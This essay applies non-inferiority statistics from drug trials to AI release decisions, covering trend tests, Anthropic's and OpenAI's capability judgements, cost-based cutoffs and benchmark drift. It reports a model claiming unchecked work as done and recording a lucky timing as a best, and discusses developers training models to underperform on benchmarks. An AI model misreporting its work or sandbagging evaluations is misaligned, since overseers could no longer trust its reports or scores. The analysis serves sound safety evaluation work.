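The trend test also has little power over short periods. The interval for Mythos 5 implies a standard error of about 2.1 points. If the rate of progress doubled, a model released two months later would be 2.3 points above the old trend line, and a one-sided test at the 0.05 level would detect the difference about 29 percent of the time. Reaching 80 percent power would take about four and a half months at the doubled rate, even if the old line were known exactly.

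The published intervals may also be too narrow. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. These subsets overlap heavily, so the results vary less than they would with new sets of benchmarks. For a score that behaves like an average, the spread across such subsets is about half the standard error. Doubling the spread to correct for this would reduce Mythos Preview's departure from the trend from 3.4 standard errors to about 1.7, and would extend the four and a half months to nine.

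Anthropic ran its own checks, removing groups of benchmarks and models and refitting the index at earlier dates to see whether each new model had looked like a break in the trend when it appeared. The size of the bend varied considerably with these choices. Anthropic considered the selection of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty.

Anthropic described the measure as a way to rule out acceleration, because if overall progress has not sped up, AI cannot be speeding it up much. But the test misses most doublings over two months, so it cannot rule one out. Overall progress could also stay the same if AI contributed more while other sources of progress slowed down. The index is therefore better suited to flagging possible acceleration, as it did for Mythos Preview, than to ruling it out.

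### The dispute over judgement

Mowshowitz wrote that with Opus 4.6 Anthropic had begun proceeding "on the basis of vibes". He argued that if a model does very well on every test for an ability, the developer should either presume that the model has it or admit that it needed better tests. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an analysis of the Opus 4.6 system card, objected that the finding rested mainly on a 16-person survey and general impressions. It also criticised Anthropic for using Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it. Anthropic had disclosed this and said it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. The critic called that circular, since the tool used to look for the problem might be its cause.

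In response to the first objection, Anthropic says it never intended passing the suite to establish the ability. The tasks were short and well defined, whereas a researcher has to manage vague projects for weeks and judge which ideas are worth pursuing. In an outside partner's test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but it was overconfident and tested its hypotheses poorly. The evaluators warned that the project was unusually easy to verify.

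Anthropic supported its judgement with examples of failures. In one, Mythos Preview finished speeding up some code, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. The example shows a lack of scientific judgement, but Anthropic picked such cases to illustrate the model's shortcomings, so they cannot show how often it fails.

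In a sample of 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5, Anthropic, with Claude's help, found 41 cases in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as done or checked when it was not. Without a matching count for human researchers, these rates do not show how far the model falls short of them, but they could support comparisons between models. If the true rate of unverified guesses fell by half, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level would have about a 76 percent chance of detecting the change with a second sample of 886.

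Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic needed better tests, and Anthropic is right that its old ones could not establish the ability, but that leaves open what a developer should do while it has no adequate test. Anthropic partly avoided this problem by adopting the safeguards anyway. After Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every more capable model, to the standard that AI R&D-4 required, and Opus 4.6 already had the required security. Misjudging whether the model had crossed the threshold would therefore have changed little in practice. A survey of employees and examples chosen by the developer are much weaker grounds for omitting safeguards when they depend on the finding.

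### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models that anyone can download. A developer cannot withdraw such a model, and users can remove its safeguards by training it further. Before the release, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It compared the fine-tuned model with existing open models and with its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" threshold.

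The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss scored lower than o3 overall. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored nearly as high as the fine-tuned version. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model.

This comparison had a clear reference and relied less on impressions than Anthropic's did. It was also cautious in one respect, because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous tasks but mostly tested the other open models as they were, which tends to overstate how much gpt-oss adds. Choosing the best existing model separately for each test has the opposite effect, because the combined reference can be stronger than any single model and the highest scores are more likely to have been raised by chance. If three existing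 models were equally capable and each score had an independent chance error of 4 points, the best of the three scores would be 3.4 points too high on average.

"Marginally" and "substantially" are claims about the size of a difference, as "only modestly" was for Opus 5.5. Without a maximum acceptable difference set in advance, outsiders could see that the scores were close but not check whether they were close enough to justify a release that OpenAI could not reverse.

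## Building a release criterion from a statistical test

The illustrative release criterion below shows how a developer can set an acceptable difference in advance. It covers one risk, help with making biological weapons, and at first uses only one benchmark.

### What the developer fixes before the test

| Choice | Illustrative setting |
|---|---|
| Reference model | The last model that had a full risk assessment of its own |
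| Benchmark | 400 unpublished virology questions, each written separately |
| Elicitation | Versions of both models that rarely refuse, with the same tools and token budget |
| Runs | One per model |
| Margin | 5 points |
| Significance level | 0.05, one-sided |

The choice of reference model matters most, because the test can only show that the candidate is not much more capable than that model. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* similarly notes that comparing two new medical treatments usually adds little knowledge if neither has much evidence behind it. The FDA asks for a comparison drug with a well-defined effect. For an AI developer, the equivalent is a model whose risks someone has assessed directly.

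The 5-point margin is a round number, but according to *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a margin tied to a substantive criterion is easier to defend. For example, *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which compares compressed programming models on 542 tasks, uses a margin of 3 points. This is below 5.2 points, the smallest gain from moving from a 3-billion- to a 7-billion-parameter model. A developer could similarly look for the smallest score increase between past models that came with a real change in risk, and set the margin below it.

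Under the EMA's draft, a company cannot justify a wider margin by saying it expects the new drug to have other advantages. By the same logic, a candidate model's usefulness to biologists does not justify tolerating a larger rise in dangerous ability, though it is a reason to count blocked research as a drawback of safeguards.

### Three possible outcomes

After running both models, the developer follows these steps:

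1. Check both models for contamination, and remove any leaked item from both scores. If the check is too weak to rule out a leak that would matter, the benchmark cannot clear the candidate.
2. Calculate the paired difference d̄, its standard error SE, and the upper bound U = d̄ + 1.645 × SE. If the test may understate the rise for some other reason, add an allowance for that bias to U.
3. Add no safeguards if U is below 5 points. Add safeguards now if d̄ is 5 points or more. Otherwise, test more deeply, and release the model in the meantime only with the added safeguards.

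In the 400-item example, d̄ is 3.0 and U is 6.2, so the candidate goes to deeper testing. If the models disagree on 60 items, the criterion gives these results:

| True rise, in points | No added safeguards | Deeper testing | Safeguards now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 18% | Less than 1% |
| 3 | 25% | 57% | 18% |
| 5 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| 8 | Less than 1% | 3% | 97% |

The plan should also describe the deeper testing, so that the developer can't keep testing until a result is reassuring. Biologists could start by reading the 36 items that only the candidate solved. For a second test on fresh items to have an 80 percent chance of clearing a candidate that is truly 3 points better, it would need the 2,300 items calculated earlier, or about 1,070 if each model is run five times and has a within-item variance of 0.05.

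A second test also gives a dangerous model a second chance to pass. If the true rise is exactly 5 points and both tests use the 0.05 level, the overall chance of a false clearance is about 7 percent. Using 0.04 for the first test and 0.02 for the second lowers that to about 5 percent.

Clearance should not be permanent. Samwald and colleagues' chapter of the EU Code requires companies to report the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold. For this criterion, those conditions would include further training, new tools and a much larger computing budget, each of which could make the tested model more capable.

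### Deriving the cutoff from costs

A developer can work out how sure it needs to be from the losses that the two possible errors would cause, instead of using the conventional 0.05 level. Let c be the loss from adding needless safeguards, L the loss from omitting safeguards that the model needed, and q the probability that the candidate's true rise is material (more than 5 points).

Adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c, because they are needless with probability 1 − q. Leaving them out has an expected cost of q × L. The developer should therefore add them when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × c, which is the same as

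q > c / (c + L)

| Loss from missing safeguards (L) | Add safeguards if q is above |
|---|---|
| 5 × c | 17% |
| 20 × c | 4.8% |
| 100 × c | 1.0% |

L is larger for a release the developer cannot reverse, such as gpt-oss. The FDA similarly expects a stricter margin when treatment failure is irreversible.

If q is 15 percent and L is 20 times c, adding safeguards has an expected cost of 0.85c and leaving them out has an expected cost of 3c. The developer should therefore add them at once, which is why the criterion keeps them on during deeper testing. That testing could save at most the 0.85c, by showing that the safeguards are needless, so it is worth doing only if it costs less.

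*Confidence Is Not a Promise* instead advises a smaller margin when a wrong action would be much worse than a review. Both methods are more cautious, but the margin determines how large a rise matters, while the cutoff determines how sure the developer must be that the rise is smaller than the margin. A criterion should state which of the two reflects how much worse a wrong action would be, so that readers can tell whether the developer has accounted for this once, twice or not at all.

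### Why this probability is not a p-value

In the 400-item example, the non-inferiority test gives a p-value of 0.15, which is the probability of observing a rise of 3 points or less if the true rise were exactly 5. The cost rule uses the probability that the true rise is above 5 given an observed rise of 3, and calculating that requires a prior.

The two numbers are equal if the prior treats every possible rise as equally plausible. In that case, requiring U to be below 5 points is the same as requiring q to be below 5 percent, which is the right cutoff when L is 19 times c. But developers usually know something about how much their models improve from one release to the next. The table shows how three invented track records, each described by a bell curve, would change the answer:

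| Past rises: average and standard deviation, in points | q before the test | q after the test | Decision if L is 20 × c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2% | 2% | No added safeguards |
| 2 and 3 | 16% | 8% | Safeguards |
| 4 and 4 | 40% | 15% | Safeguards |

The track record also affects how much a pass means. Suppose half of all candidates are equal to the reference and half are 5 points better. The criterion clears 82 percent of the equal ones and 4 percent of the better ones, so about 5 percent of cleared models are 5 points better. If nine candidates in ten are 5 points better, that share rises to about 31 percent under the same criterion.

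Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, calculated a similar probability for 174 medical trials, the chance that a treatment that passed was worse than the standard. Each trial's test had at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing a treatment that was worse by the full margin. They assumed that 69 percent of new treatments were worse than the standard, and simulated each trial 10,000 times. In the median trial, the chance that a passing treatment was worse was 56 percent. Much of that chance comes from treatments that are worse by less than the margin, which the trials were not meant to exclude. When they assumed that 50 percent of new treatments were worse, the average chance was 36 percent.

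The upper bound does not depend on a prior, so it is the better basis for a rule that outsiders have to check. The developer can still publish q for several priors chosen in advance, and treat a high q as a reason to test further even if the candidate passed. A prior centred on zero would be hard to defend, because almost every new model is more capable than the last.

### Several benchmarks

A developer worried about several dangerous skills could clear a candidate only if it passes on every benchmark. If the candidate is truly 5 or more points better on one of them, it passes that benchmark at most about 5 percent of the time, so it can't pass all of them more often than that, however many there are. The developer therefore doesn't need the multiple-testing corrections described earlier to control false clearance.

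But harmless models often fail this rule, as they do the EU Code's similar one. With ten independent tests, an equal model passes all of them only about 14 percent of the time. Having three outcomes makes this less of a problem, because most of these failures lead only to deeper testing on one or two benchmarks. About 7 percent of equal models would reach "safeguards now" on at least one of the ten.

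METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, has a similar structure. A model that doesn't score below a fixed threshold on every listed benchmark must go through a fuller set of evaluations. These thresholds are well below the scores of human experts and the leading models of early 2024, which leaves room for error.

Raising an equal model's chance of passing all ten benchmarks to 80 percent would take about 800 items in each. Fewer, longer benchmarks use items more efficiently. If the same 4,000 items were divided into four benchmarks of 1,000, an equal model would pass all four about 97 percent of the time. But four benchmarks may leave out a skill that ten would cover, so the developer should first decide which skills matter and then write enough items for each.

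Averaging the benchmarks would require even fewer test items, but it can hide a jump in one skill. If the score on one of ten equally long benchmarks rises by 10 points and the others don't change, the average rises by only 1 point. With 4,000 items in total, the upper bound on the average rise would typically be about 2 points, and the candidate would pass.

If a rule releases a model unless a test detects harm, correcting for multiple tests can make the rule more likely to miss harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) considers an update that lowers performance by 0.20 when the largest tolerable drop is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases unless the test detects harm would release this update about 56 percent of the time, compared with 0.08 percent for a non-inferiority rule. With a Bonferroni correction for ten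 tests, the first rule would release it about 86 percent of the time.

### Drift across successive references

As in the earlier example, five releases, each 3 points more capable than the last, can add up to a 15-point rise if each model becomes the next reference. On a benchmark of 2,300 items, each release has about an 80 percent chance of passing, so all five pass about a third of the time. With 400 items, the chance of five passes in a row is about one in a thousand. A larger benchmark therefore makes drift easier when the reference keeps moving.

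If the original model stays the reference, the second release is already 6 points above it and passes less than 1 percent of the time on the 2,300-item benchmark.

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four consecutive trials whose new treatments are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent less effective than the original standard. Poorly run trials make it worse, because participants who switch to the other treatment make the two groups more alike. If 10 percent switch, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent.

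Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of 11 trials to measure how often drift happens. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and each later one tested whether a new drug kept at least half of the current standard's effect. Drift was rare when each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. In the case they describe in most detail, an ineffective drug was approved in only 0.6 percent of the series. New drugs were sometimes better than the standard and sometimes worse, so the standard's effectiveness rose as well as fell.

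The results were much worse when fewer and fewer patients could respond to the drugs and each new drug was, on average, slightly weaker than the current standard. In one such setting, 23 percent of the series ended with an ineffective drug being approved, even with the correct analysis. AI development is closer to this second case, because developers build each model to be more capable than the last and the changes rarely cancel out.

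The first drug in a series also mattered. In one setting, series that later approved an ineffective drug had usually started with an overestimate of the first drug's effect. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by storing the score from one lucky run of the reference model. With 400 items and a within-item variance of 0.05, chance variation between runs is typically about 1.1 points. If the stored score is a point too high, every later candidate looks a point less dangerous than it is. Averaging several runs of the reference reduces this error.

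*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparison drug's original placebo trials. The EU Code does something similar by requiring a full assessment for newer reference models, which ties their status to a direct judgement of risk. But Samwald and colleagues let companies reuse parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", so an early mistake could pass from one reference model to the next.

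A fixed reference cannot last indefinitely either. Newer models' results differ from the reference's on more items, which widens the interval, and the benchmark eventually saturates. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current estimated level of danger and tests for more severe dangers, which would give the developer harder items before it needs them. When the developer replaces the reference, the new one should have the safeguards that its full assessment required. Later candidates that pass the comparison would then need at least those safeguards.

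### Objections to a numerical rule

A developer can game any published criterion. It could train the candidate to do badly on the kinds of questions in the benchmark while leaving related abilities intact. It could also repeat the procedure with slightly different versions of the model. If the true rise is 5 points, five independent attempts give about a 23 percent chance of at least one false clearance. An outside body can make both tactics harder by drawing the items from a private bank after the developer has frozen the model, and by counting the attempts. Under METR's template, developers publish their scores with each release, share information with an outside auditor every three to six months and undergo a yearly check of whether they followed the policy. None of this fully prevents gaming, but a developer that relies on unwritten judgement has even more freedom to reach the result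 it wants.

Another objection is that a sharp line gives false precision. In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, two of the non-inferiority tests had p-values of 0.051 after a Holm correction, which should not be treated as different evidence from 0.049. The paper also reports that its main verdicts would be the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. Varying the margin this way is a useful check for any criterion. In the 400-item example, every margin from just above 3 to 6.2 points leads to deeper testing, so the result does not depend on whether 5 is exactly right. The cost rule also works with rough estimates. If q is 15 percent, the developer should add safeguards whenever L is more than about six times c, so it doesn't need to know whether the ratio is 10 or 100.

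The FDA allows some flexibility near a margin. If a trial was supposed to rule out losing 50 percent of a drug's effect and ruled out only a loss of 52 percent, the agency may still accept it. This flexibility makes sense for a regulator judging another organisation's product, but a developer judging its own model has an incentive to accept every near miss.

The cost objection is stronger, because writing 1,070 new virology questions would take scarce experts away from other safety work. However, only a developer who wants to leave out safeguards needs the test. If testing costs more than the safeguards, the developer can add them and skip the test. The safeguards would still burden biologists, whose lost work belongs in c. A small company may also be less able than a large one to pay for evidence that its model is harmless.

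Testing also delays release. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, which is long for a company that releases models every two months. The criterion reduces the delay by allowing release with safeguards while deeper testing continues. This works only if the safeguards are effective and the developer can change them after release, so it would not work for a model that anyone can download.

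The most serious objection to a fixed rule is that it may miss a danger an expert would notice. The EMA's draft addresses this by treating a successful non-inferiority test as one part of the evidence, which does not automatically lead to approval. An AI developer could similarly let its experts add safeguards to a model that passed, but require them to publish new evidence before removing safeguards from a model that failed.

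Outsiders can check such a rule only if they have the numbers behind the result. None of the claims that *Certifying Compressed Language Models* audited included the rate at which the two models disagreed, so the paper had to estimate it from other models. For a benchmark of separately written items, a developer could avoid this by publishing four counts: how many items both models got right, how many only the candidate got right, how many only the reference got right, and how many neither got right. Anyone could then recalculate the upper bound without the developer revealing any dangerous questions.
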